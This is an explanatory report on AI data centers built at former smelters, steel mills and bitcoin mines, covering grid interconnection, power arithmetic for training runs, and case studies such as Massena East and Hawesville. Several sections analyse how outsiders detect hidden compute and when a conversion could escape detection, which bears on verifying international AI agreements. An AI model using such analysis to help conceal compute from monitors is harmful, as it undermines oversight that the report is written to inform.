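# AI Data Centers at Former Smelters, Steel Mills and Bitcoin Mines, and Whether Outsiders Can Detect Them

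## What signals reveal a new AI data center, and why might an old industrial site not give them?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. These sites commonly draw tens to hundreds of megawatts (MW) of electricity, on the scale of heavy industry, and the newest draw a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more. Few points on a power grid can supply that much to one customer. Aluminum smelters, steel mills and bitcoin-mining campuses already occupy some of them, and developers have begun turning such places into data centers. *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role*, a trade-press report from AlCircle, attributes their appeal to the high-capacity power equipment already on site. One example is the former smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky. Plautz (2026), in *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access*, treated its sale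 as a sign of the race for cheap power.

Several groups outside the AI companies want to know where AI data centers are. Utilities have to keep the grid stable, researchers try to measure how much computing the companies have, and governments would want to check on each other if they ever signed one of the proposed international agreements limiting AI. A data center built on a bare field is easier to notice because the owner applies for power, and then a substation and a power line go up next to the building. Some worry that a data center at a former smelter would show fewer signs, because the substation that fed the smelter may have stood there for fifty years.

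### How a large user gets its power

A customer's load is the electrical power it draws from the grid. Houses and shops draw theirs from local distribution wires. A customer with a load above roughly 20 MW normally connects directly to the high-voltage transmission system, and getting permission to do that takes a long time, according to *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the energy nonprofit RMI.

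The customer starts by telling the utility where the site is, how many megawatts it wants, at what voltage and by when. If the local wires can't carry that load, the next step is a formal interconnection request, sometimes with a fee. The transmission company then does three studies. A feasibility study gives a rough cost and date, based mostly on engineering judgment. A system impact study adds the new load to a computer model of the grid and tests it under difficult conditions (summer and winter peaks, spring days with low demand) to find where the grid would violate reliability standards. A facilities study produces construction drawings for the fixes. After these studies, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement, and the customer often has to put down a large deposit.

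Transmission voltage is far too high for use inside a building, so the site next needs a substation, a yard of transformers, breakers and metal frames that lowers the voltage and can be seen from the road. The customer may get a bay in an existing substation or need a new one with its own line. Sometimes the studies also show that distant lines need strengthening. After testing, the utility switches on the supply and the load climbs, usually in steps. In Texas, the customer must file a schedule of those steps in advance, according to *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) from ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state.

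RMI estimates that the whole process takes several months to several years. *Power from the Grid*, an online textbook chapter, says large projects often face delays of two to five years. A site that has already completed the process is valuable to an AI company in a hurry because it has a power allocation, the maximum power it may draw under its contract and grid connection.

New-load signals are outside signs that a large new electricity user is arriving. A new substation is in plain view, but usually only a few parties see an interconnection request. In Texas, ERCOT's rules, *Large Load Additions at New or Modification of Existing Load Interconnection(s)*, set up a confidential mailing list for large-load information and restrict it to ERCOT and the transmission companies. The public gets a monthly chart of totals. In November 2025, ERCOT put the combined total at 5,302 MW for all the large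 loads it had tracked since 2022 and seen running.

Cooling and electrical losses use part of a site's power allocation, so not all of it reaches the chips. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report by grid engineers, cites an industry average of about 1.56 and a Google average of 1.09. For planning at peak demand, the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs AI data centers, assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. With those values, a 400 MW allocation would leave a critical IT load (the power available to the computers) of about 333 MW (400 / 1.2) or 286 MW (400 / 1.4).

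### Who is watching, and what they can learn

The local utility and the grid operator are by far the best placed to detect a new data center. They hold the contract and read the meter, so nobody can draw 400 MW from the grid without their knowledge, but they may not know what the power is for. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert from the body that writes North America's grid-reliability standards, reported that grid companies generally lacked adequate processes for dealing with computing loads. It urged them to ask each facility whether it does ordinary computing, AI training, inference (running a finished model) or cryptocurrency mining, and to install recorders that capture its electrical behavior during disturbances. Companies face no penalty for ignoring these recommendations, and a utility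 that knows what a facility does has no particular reason to publish it.

Researchers without access to the sites work from public material. Epoch AI finds leads in company announcements, news, social media and other databases, then examines satellite images and permits. It looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. It can estimate the power going to the computers from the number and size of the fans, and it estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its data covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably missing because Epoch focuses on large, recent data centers, not because anyone is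 hiding it.

Leads from other sources matter as much as satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* rates ordinary satellite pictures as good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers without prior leads. In one of its examples, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the pictures show three substations. The local utility had published capacities for two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as big as the 150 MW substation, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility's later statements confirmed this. The estimate depended on the utility having published the capacity of a substation that size.

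Foreign intelligence services have tools that no research group has. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list methods a state can use without the other side's permission: visible-light and infrared imaging, grid data from espionage, customs records of chip shipments, financial intelligence, and insiders willing to talk. They also warn that a state might disguise a data center as some other energy-hungry facility.

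Detection depends heavily on size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably pick out data centers above 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them, but this figure rests on a single open-source test. They are less hopeful about power records, because reading them requires the utility's cooperation and many other customers also draw a steady 10 MW. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret buildings. They worry about small, scattered clusters that train one model together. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs only about 6 MW, so this concern applies more to a small part of a 400 MW smelter than to the whole site.

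### How smelters, mills, mines and AI clusters draw power

An aluminum smelter makes metal in a potline, a long series of electrolytic cells with a steady direct current running through them. The current has to stay on day and night because cells that cool too far freeze solid, so a smelter's hourly demand is nearly constant. Electricity is also a large part of a smelter's costs, which makes it hard for smelters to compete with data centers for power. S&P Global quotes Alcoa's finance chief, Molly Beerman, as looking for power at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour when data centers pay more than $100.

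These steel mills melt scrap in electric arc furnaces. The arcs stretch, break and strike again as the scrap shifts and collapses beneath them, so power demand fluctuates from second to second. Demand also drops between batches, while the crew empties and refills the furnace. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, a compliance firm's summary of an earlier NERC alert, groups arc furnaces with data centers and crypto mines as loads that can vary sharply within a minute.

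A bitcoin mine is a shed or a field of containers full of single-purpose chips that compete with other miners' chips to solve a numerical puzzle and earn new coins. Meier and colleagues describe a mine's electricity load as stable until power prices make it worth shutting the mine down. Mines typically have neither backup generators nor batteries to keep them running through a power cut, whereas an AI data center usually has at least generators.

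The thousands of chips in an AI training cluster compute, pause to exchange results and compute again in step, so the cluster's power use rises and falls with each round. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method for detecting that pattern, though its test used synthetic data because measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. Meier and colleagues rate AI training as highly variable and inference as moderately so, and note that a training run can start or stop at a moment's notice. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, describe large computing sites as a continuous, flat load. These descriptions are probably compatible, because a busy cluster's load looks much like a smelter's when averaged over an hour but not when measured many times a second. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* broadly contrasts the new electronic loads, which change rapidly and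 drop suddenly, with traditional large industrial complexes, a distinction that fits smelters well but arc furnaces rather poorly.

### The argument that a conversion would go unseen

Put as a series of steps, the argument runs:

1. An old industrial site already has a large power allocation, with the substation and lines to deliver it.
2. Computing that stays within that allocation produces no new-load signals.
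3. Observers depend on new-load signals to find AI data centers.
4. Therefore computing at an old industrial site would go unseen.

The evidence for whether a site really has its power allocation would be the current supply agreement, the condition of the transformers, and the utility's view of whether a right to 400 MW survives the closure of the plant that used it. The power a smelter drew in its best year is fairly weak evidence of how much its next owner will be allowed to draw.

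The argument that an old industrial site can hide a new AI data center holds only if the conversion produces no new signals. Utility rules are one way to test this. In New York, National Grid's *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections* requires a system study for requests above certain sizes, which it defines as "new load or load increase". A customer that changes how it uses its power but not how many megawatts it draws might say that the change is neither. Real conversions are a better test because they show whether the new owner filed a request anyway and whether a new substation went up beside the old one.

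Outside observers do not seem to depend on signals of new electrical load. Epoch AI has used new-load announcements from MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, but it also uses press reports and company statements, and cooling units and generators are visible in satellite images whatever the history of the power line. Even so, a data center at a former smelter may be harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident in satellites partly because a big cooling plant looks out of place on a small building, and smelter buildings are large. A set of known conversions with dates would settle the matter by allowing researchers to calculate the detection lag, which is the time between a specified event at the site, such as the first building work or the first AI load, and its identification by outsiders.

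A data center at a former smelter can be "unseen" in several ways, even though the smelter's location is well known. An observer could miss the change of use, notice it but misjudge the size, or get both right and not know whose chips are inside. Epoch AI often can't tell whose chips a site holds, even when it has analyzed the site thoroughly.

### Three kinds of conversion

The meter readings at a converted site depend on what the old plant is doing when the computers arrive. For example, a hypothetical site might have an allocation of 400 MW.

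| | Before | During the switch | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle-site reuse | near 0 MW | near 0 MW | 400 MW |
| Load replacement | 400 MW | falls, perhaps close to 0 MW | 400 MW |
| Shared supply | 360 MW | 360 MW | 400 MW |

In idle-site reuse, a data center takes over the grid connection of a plant that has already shut down. Even if the power allocation is old, the grid operator has to supply 400 MW that nobody was using last year, and it would almost certainly notice.

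In load replacement, the plant runs until computing takes its place, and electricity demand ends up where it began. Demand dips in between because the old equipment has to stop before the new equipment can use its power. The dip could last for months at a smelter that needs new buildings, but it might be much shallower at a bitcoin mine that converts one hall at a time. An observer with only annual totals could miss the change, but daily readings would give them good reason to investigate.

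With shared supply, the computers run beside a working plant and use the same power connection. In this example, the plant uses 360 MW and the computers use the spare 40 MW, so the total rises by 11%. If the plant cuts its own use by 40 MW, the total doesn't change. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, and Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 of them need about 10 MW. At that rate, 40 MW would run about 40,000, four times the number at which they expect satellites to detect a data center that nobody has tried to hide.

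## Why do developers want old smelters and steel mills, and which have they taken?

Data centers can pay roughly three times as much for electricity as aluminum smelters can. Alcoa's Molly Beerman gives figures of $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for a smelter and more than $100 for a data center. Alcoa, the largest US aluminum producer, has an interest on both sides, since it buys power for its working smelters and hopes to sell closed plants to data center developers. But SAFE, a US energy-policy group, has arrived at similar numbers. It calculates that a new smelter needs power at about $40 per MWh for decades to compete worldwide, while a data center can still operate normally at about $115, according to 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix that relays Bloomberg's reporting. The two sets of figures aren't quite equivalent, because Beerman was describing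 what data centers pay and SAFE what they can afford.

A 400 MW smelter running day and night uses about 3.5 million MWh a year (400 MW × 8,760 hours). That electricity costs $105 million at $30 per MWh, $140 million at $40, $350 million at $100 and $403 million at $115.

Smelters struggle to absorb the difference because each ton takes so much electricity. Hawesville and the New Madrid smelter in Missouri needed 15 to 16 MWh per metric ton, according to Bell, in *From smelters to servers*. At that rate, 400 MW makes about 226,000 tons a year, and paying $100 per MWh instead of $40 adds roughly $930 to the cost of each ton. American buyers have lately been paying a premium over the world price that is well above that. In January 2026, the premium for metal delivered to the Midwest was 96.8 cents a pound, or about $2,130 a ton (S&P Global, 2026). That was nearly four times the level of a year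 earlier, mainly because of tariffs. In theory, a US smelter might therefore be able to pay data center prices for power while the tariffs last. But the tariffs are a poor basis for building a smelter, which needs decades of cheap power, because a government can drop them at any time.

For an AI company, power costs little compared with chips. If 10,000 H100s need about 10 MW, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume, a 400 MW site can run about 400,000 of them, and a power bill of $350 million a year comes to $875 per chip annually. H100s have sold for tens of thousands of dollars each, and they lose value while they sit without power.

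These buyers therefore care more about when power arrives than what it costs. Landon Lill, a lawyer who arranges power for AI sites, told The Information that the answer for now is to find somebody who had a power connection but never got their project fully going. Kerri Langlais of TeraWulf, the company converting Hawesville, similarly says that sites with power equipment in place and a real prospect of electricity soon are getting scarce. Old smelters may also come with industrial zoning and water rights.

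The owners of these sites have reasons to sell. A closed smelter earns nothing and can cost money for years. Alcoa shut its smelter at Wenatchee, Washington, in 2015, and three years later it still had to pay $62.4 million under the plant's electricity agreement. According to TribLive, Beerman told investors that selling old sites could bring in $500 million to $1 billion, which would offset more than $1 billion of spending on pollution cleanup through 2030.

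### Massena East, New York

Alcoa began smelting at Massena, near the Canadian border, in 1903 because the St. Lawrence River provided cheap hydropower. The town eventually had two smelters. Alcoa closed one potline at Massena East in 2013 and the other two, with 84,000 tons of yearly capacity, in 2014, because the plant couldn't compete with cheaper producers abroad. Massena West, next door, still makes aluminum.

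Bitcoin mining began in part of the empty plant in 2018. WHRO (2019) carried an NPR report from inside the plant, where the company Coinmint was running its machines in a building designed for the extreme heat of smelting.

凤凰网 reports that the site can now supply up to 435 MW. Baxtel, a data center directory, gives the same number but calls it transformer capacity, which is not the same as a power allocation. The figure is surprisingly high. At 15.5 MWh per ton, the two potlines that closed in 2014 would have drawn about 150 MW together. Even with a third potline of the same size and older, less efficient cells, the smelter probably drew well under 300 MW in its last years. Either Alcoa left behind far more transformer capacity than its last potlines needed, or someone added more later. The supply contract would show how much of the 435 MW the site has a right to draw.

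NYDIG, a bitcoin company, wants to turn the whole site into a data center drawing as much as 635 MW, and has applied for the additional 200 MW. The plan would increase the site's power supply by almost half, and the application is an ordinary sign of new load, so the argument that a conversion would go unseen doesn't apply here.

In April 2026, Alcoa's chief executive, Bill Oplinger, named NYDIG as the likely buyer of the smelter site and said the deal should be done around the middle of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a moratorium on new data centers in New York. By September, Alcoa was still only "very close" to selling. Marcellus Drilling News' *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026) argued that the state had made it illegal to develop the land Alcoa was offering. The outlet is plainly hostile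 to the moratorium and may overstate how clearly it applies to a site that already houses computers. Other developers are still pursuing projects despite the moratorium. WRVO's *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (2026) describes a bitcoin-mining plant in the Finger Lakes that wants to convert and is asking for another 200 MW from the grid.

In October, Alcoa announced that it had agreed to sell parts of Massena East to a data center company for up to $315 million. It didn't name the company, but NYDIG is the most likely buyer given Oplinger's interview.

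Meanwhile, the town has been arguing about the project in public. Its board rejected a six-month town moratorium, according to North Country Now's *Massena town board split on future of data centers in North Country*. New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026) reported a 3–2 vote to advance the 635 MW project, which would have 1.5 million square feet of floor space. In November, the Akwesasne Mohawk Tribe called for a moratorium at a meeting that ended with police on standby, according to North Country Now's *Packed house at Massena Town Board*. The board then drafted a local law on data centers and held a hearing on December 3. Residents spoke for more than two and a half hours, and the tone was noticeably friendlier, according to North Country Now's *Data center proposal finds moderate support*.

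An observer could hardly miss a project like this. It would be harder to tell from outside when the site switched from bitcoin to AI within the existing 435 MW. The miners took over an idle site in 2018, but replacing working mining machines with AI chips would be load replacement.

### Alcoa's other sites, and the ones already sold

Massena East is one of ten closed or curtailed US sites that Alcoa named to investors in October 2025. Early in 2026, Oplinger expected to complete the first sale by the end of June and said two more could quickly follow, according to Ritenbaugh's *Alcoa courts data center industry*. Alcoa reached the Massena agreement about four months after that date, and the sale has not yet closed. If Alcoa receives the full $315 million, the sale would supply between a third and two-thirds of the money it hopes to raise from all ten sites over five years.

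At least three of the ten sites that Bloomberg calls "former smelter sites" never made aluminum metal, according to Bell's histories, so the label makes the supply of inherited power sound larger than it is. Addy, in Washington, produced magnesium. Fort Meade, in Florida, made a chemical that smelters use, and Sherwin Copano, in Texas, holds waste from an alumina refinery. Alcoa finished demolishing the aluminum smelter at Badin, North Carolina, in 2012. The smelter in Tennessee drew on four dams with about 366 MW of capacity through its own high-voltage lines, but it shut its potlines in 2010, and a buyer would have to find out how much of that supply is still available.

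Alcoa is also looking for buyers abroad, mainly in Australia and Italy. Beerman singled out a former refinery near Perth as a strong candidate for sale or lease, though not necessarily to a data center company.

For anyone trying to find AI data centers, Alcoa has in effect published a list of places to watch. Several former smelters outside the list have already changed hands or found a developer:

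| Site | Smelter's history | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastalco, Maryland | Closed 2010 | Not stated | Sold in 2021 for $100 million, for a data center campus |
| Rockdale, Texas | Curtailed from 2008, closed 2017 | Up to 200 MW for computers if the tenant expands | Sold in 2021 for $240 million; chipmaker AMD later leased space |
| Intalco, Washington | Curtailed 2020, closed 2023 | Not stated | Energy company AltaGas holds development rights |
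| Hawesville, Kentucky | Idled 2022 | About 480 MW | Sold in 2026 for $200 million; under conversion for the AI company Anthropic |

Of these sites, Hawesville is the clearest case of reused power, because its buyer acquired a live substation and high-voltage lines. The evidence is weaker for Eastalco and Intalco. The Eastalco buyers got 2,100 acres that Alcoa had prepared for redevelopment, but Alcoa (2021) described the deal as a sale of land, which leaves it unclear whether they also got the old grid connection. Intalco is still connected to the grid, and AltaGas has the right to develop about 1,600 acres there, but that doesn't amount to a data center project.

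At every smelter in the table, and at Massena East, metal production had stopped years before the sale. In the terms used earlier, these are all examples of idle-site reuse.

### Factories that never opened, and steel

A developer can also take over power infrastructure built for a factory that never used it. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a utility built one of the largest substations in the country for Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that had promised a giant LCD screen factory. After Foxconn backed out, Microsoft, which was supplying the computing to train OpenAI's models, found the substation finished and unused, and built its Fairwater data center there. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by The Information, estimates that Fairwater now runs more than 350 MW of AI work and could reach 2,000 MW or more.

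Observers who rely on new substations as a warning of data centers could have been misled at Fairwater, where the substation was easy to see but appeared to be for a Foxconn screen factory. They would have needed other evidence, such as Microsoft's purchase or the buildings themselves, to correct that mistake. Something similar may happen in Wilbarger County, Texas, where Google plans a data center on a site that the power company AES had prepared for a hydrogen plant. AES already had land and grid connections when its partner withdrew.

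Meta replaced ordinary processors with AI chips in five data centers it already owned in New Albany, Ohio. Meta says the work took months. The buildings and their power supply were already there, so this conversion comes closer than any smelter conversion to showing no signs of new electricity demand. Outsiders know about it because Meta described it in a blog post.

Companies were putting computers in old steel plants before the AI boom. NPR's 2019 report from Massena mentioned data operations in a former Pennsylvania steel plant, a North Carolina textile mill and an Alabama coal-fired power plant. The report didn't name the steel plant or give its power, so it shows only that such a site can hold a data center, not whether the new occupants took over the mill's power allocation or just its buildings. This matters because an empty steel shed with a modest new connection would produce the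 usual signals, while a mill whose high-voltage lines and main substation still worked might not. The special transformers that feed an arc furnace, however, would be of little use to computers.

### The case for keeping the power for metal

Many people in and around the aluminum industry would rather use this electricity to make metal. In 2000, the United States had 25 active primary smelters, which make new aluminum from ore. S&P Global counts four today. Plautz cites a US Geological Survey count of six, which presumably includes idle plants, since only two ran at full capacity in 2025. Joe Quinn of SAFE says rich technology companies are outbidding low-margin industries for power, and he wants more transmission lines so that the country can have both. Annie Sartor of Industrious Labs, which campaigns for cleaner heavy industry, told Plautz that only the biggest cloud companies' data centers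 now seem able to get large power contracts.

Century Aluminum, which owned the Hawesville smelter in Kentucky, won a federal grant of up to $500 million for a new smelter and had considered building it in the state. In early 2026 it chose Oklahoma, then sold Hawesville to TeraWulf within weeks. Kentucky Governor Andy Beshear's office, which had helped with the grant application, called the news disappointing. The old smelter had employed more than 600 people, and officials expect the data center to need only a fraction as many. Oklahoma's commerce director, John Budd, said his state could host data centers too but was concentrating on manufacturing because of the jobs.

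John Holbrook, who leads a council of construction unions in Kentucky, Ohio and West Virginia, regretted losing the new smelter but welcomes data centers. He thinks they could provide well-paid construction work for a decade or more, according to Gallucci in *Loss of green smelter highlights Kentucky’s need for clean electricity*. His members would build either kind of plant, but people who used to run potlines have less to gain from data centers.

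Competition from AI doesn't explain why the old smelters closed. Massena East, Badin, Wenatchee and the Tennessee plant stopped production before AI companies wanted hundreds of megawatts, and Century blamed Hawesville's closure on the energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Beerman herself doubts that Alcoa's existing smelters compete directly with data centers.

The complaint is stronger when applied to future production. Century originally expected to idle Hawesville for only 9 to 12 months, and the sale ended any chance of a restart. New Madrid, idle since January 2024, could face the same choice between a restart and a sale, because people in the industry widely thought it was technically able to run again. New smelters are even more exposed because they need so much power. Matt Meenan of the Aluminum Association, a trade group, says a single one needs about 11 million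 MWh a year, or about 1,250 MW around the clock. That is far more than any of the closed plants described here needed, so his figure fits only a very large new smelter, which would compete for power with the biggest AI campuses. Recycling reduces the loss somewhat, since it already provides about 80% of US aluminum production and uses little electricity.

Some smelters keep their power, usually because a public supplier has agreed to provide it. Century plans to restart idle capacity at its Mt. Holly smelter in South Carolina after extending a contract with the state-owned utility Santee Cooper through 2031. At Massena West, Alcoa (2025) secured 240 MW from the New York Power Authority for ten years from April 2026, and announced a $60 million investment in the plant. The state can extend that contract twice, by five years each time, but only if Alcoa keeps at least 500 full-time jobs there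 and invests more, according to CNYBJ, a business journal in central New York. A data center would struggle to meet the jobs condition, so if Alcoa replaced the potlines with computers, it would probably lose the extensions and the cheap power.

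## Do these sites have enough power to train a frontier model?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time. A 400 MW smelter has more than enough power to train most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, but far too little to supply a whole AI company, which also needs computers for research and for answering its users.

### From tonnes of aluminum to megawatts

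Smelter owners usually publish output in tonnes, not power in megawatts. Converting one to the other is easy because a smelter runs day and night. For a plant that makes 250,000 tonnes a year and uses 14 MWh per tonne:

- 250,000 tonnes × 14 MWh = 3.5 million MWh a year
- 3.5 million MWh / 8,760 hours = about 400 MW

Fourteen MWh is a little low for an old American plant. At 15.5 MWh, the middle of Bell's range for Hawesville and New Madrid, the same output needs about 442 MW.

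An error of 10% is tolerable, but using output from the wrong year can cause a much larger one, because owners often shut a smelter one potline at a time. Suppose this plant had three equal potlines and ran only one in its last years. It would have made about 83,000 tonnes a year, which implies a load of 133 MW, while its grid connection might still carry 400 MW. Something like this may have happened at Massena East, where the transformers can supply far more than the last potlines needed. The plant's full rated output is a better starting point than its final year's production, and the supply contract is better than either.

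### How large the sites are

Bitcoin miners already describe their sites in megawatts, but their figures don't all measure the same thing. Stephanie's *Core Scientific shifts Bitcoin mining site toward 1.5GW AI data center plan* reports that the mining company Core Scientific has been using 300 MW at Pecos, Texas. Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026) gives 526 MW for Helios, a former mine that the crypto company Galaxy is converting for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. The Helios figure is critical IT load, which excludes cooling and electrical losses. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for those, Helios would draw somewhere between 630 and 740 MW from outside the site.

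| Site | Old use | Power | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios, Texas | Bitcoin mine | 526 MW | Critical IT load for one tenant, over three phases |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | Smelter | About 480 MW | Power at the site |
| Massena East, New York | Smelter, then bitcoin mine | 435 MW | Transformer capacity |
| Alcoa's Tennessee smelter | Smelter | About 366 MW | Capacity of the dams that once supplied it |
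| Pecos, Texas | Bitcoin mine | 300 MW | Power used for mining before the conversion |
| Rockdale, Texas | Smelter | Up to 200 MW | Power for computers if the tenant expands |

Adding these figures up would be a mistake. The Tennessee figure in particular is a guess at how much power a buyer might recover, since Alcoa stopped smelting there well over a decade ago.

The best-known baseline for the mining industry as a whole is from early 2024, when the US Energy Information Administration counted 137 mining sites. It had power figures for 101 of them, totaling 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW each on average. The count roughly indicates how much power miners had then, but it is nearly three years old and many miners have since turned to AI, so it is a poor guide to how much still goes to bitcoin.

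### The power for one training run

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, and 10²⁶ is a common dividing line in AI regulation. The power needed for a run of that size depends on the chips, how busy they are and how long the run lasts. One reasonable set of assumptions is:

- The developer uses Nvidia H100 chips and 16-bit numbers. At that precision, an H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
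- The chips achieve 40% of that maximum, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.
- The run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.
- Each chip, with its share of the server around it, draws 1.3 kilowatts (kW).

One chip then does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations over the whole run (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 million). Reaching 10²⁶ operations therefore takes roughly 32,500 chips, which draw about 42 MW at 1.3 kW each. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW per chip, which would lower the total to 32 MW.

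Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which raises the power needed from 42 MW to 48 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the run would draw about 67 MW from the grid. That is about a sixth of a 400 MW allocation, so the smelter site could power nearly six of these runs at once, or one run that finishes in about 15 days. Hawesville could power seven runs at once, and the average mine in the 2024 count had enough power for one.

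The estimate depends heavily on the assumed number format and length of the training run. Epoch believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. If the chips stayed as busy, this would halve the number of chips needed and the power drawn from the grid, to about 34 MW. Doubling the length of the run would also halve the power. An outsider who knows only how many operations it took to train a model therefore can't work out how large the site was.

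Newer chips need less power for the same work. Nvidia's B200, which many data centers installed in 2025, can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and draws perhaps 1.8 kW, including its share of the server's power. The same run would need about 12,900 B200s, which would draw 23 MW, or 37 MW at the grid connection.

Two trends in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* allow a rough check on this. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single AI site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. If both trends hold, computing per megawatt at the largest sites grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Over the two and a quarter years since the H100 sites of August 2024, the power needed for the same computing would fall from 42 MW to about 19 MW. This is slightly below the B200 figure, as expected if the newest sites have chips newer than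 the B200.

The price of a site with power is also a small part of the total cost of an AI data center. TeraWulf paid $200 million for the Hawesville site. Epoch estimates the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, about two-thirds of it for servers and networking. At that rate, a 400 MW site with 286 MW of IT power would cost around $11 billion to build and equip.

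### How large recent runs have been

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but on December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that quotes the article, says that many took considerably less and that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

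On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude, and he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had earlier told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Sonnet 3.7 wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model either and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025).

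The word "most" allows for exceptions, which may be the most capable models. Vladimir Nesov, a forum commenter who estimates training runs from public clues, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model line, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. He supposes 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the larger model that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. He also guesses that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, half his earlier guess. That is close to the worked example above, but he revised his guess in response to Anthropic's statement, so it isn't independent confirmation.

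The same arithmetic gives the grid power for each of these sizes, assuming 90 days, 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization:

| Size of the run | With H100s | With B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 7 MW | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | 67 MW | 37 MW |
| 3 × 10²⁶ (Nesov's figure for Fable 5.0) | 200 MW | 110 MW |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ (his figure for the next model) | 1,010 MW | 550 MW |

A 400 MW site could handle every run here except the largest. If Nesov is right, it could still complete that one given more time, since 400 MW of B200s and their cooling would finish it in about 125 days.

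The 10²⁵ row matters because Anthropic has recommended that size since June as the threshold for regulating large developers' models. That is a tenth of the threshold it called a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. McCandlish argues that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss some capable models. But a run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 4 to 7 MW, which is below the roughly 20 MW at which customers normally connect to the transmission system and the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to be reliable. An old smelter offers no particular advantage at that size, because many ordinary industrial buildings can get as much power.

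backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish improvements in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than its designers assumed, more clusters are big enough. Another commenter in the thread concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan allows for, and that a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

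Nesov replies that the answer depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. He estimates that training methods new in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. On his figures, a developer using them would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5.0, and more to match the current Fable 5.2. This objection is fair, and it keeps sites of several tens of megawatts relevant for now. But it won't hold for long if algorithms keep improving at anything like that rate, because another threefold gain would cut the power needed for the same run to about 12 MW with B200s.

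### The largest campuses, and what a company needs

The largest AI sites have much more power than any single run in the table requires, except possibly Nesov's next model. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first in early November, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. The ranking has since changed, with Colossus 2 listed at 1,246 MW in 钛媒体's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, a Chinese news item from December 6. It also reports Elon Musk's statement that this capacity will double in about 30 days, which would bring it to about 2,500 MW. In November, Epoch projected 1,531 MW for the finished site.

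A converted 400 MW smelter would have 286 MW of IT power, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's. If the record doubles every ten months, 286 MW would have matched it in about spring 2025. That date fits the history of individual sites fairly well. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 as the largest site by computing capacity in February 2025, with 200,000 H100-equivalents, and by the arithmetic above that many H100s would need about 296 MW of IT power.

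Comparing a smelter with the record holder can mislead, though, because, as Epoch AI warns, companies can divide a data center between users or run many jobs in parallel. New Carlisle's size suggests how much Anthropic wants to do in one place, which may include far more than training one model.

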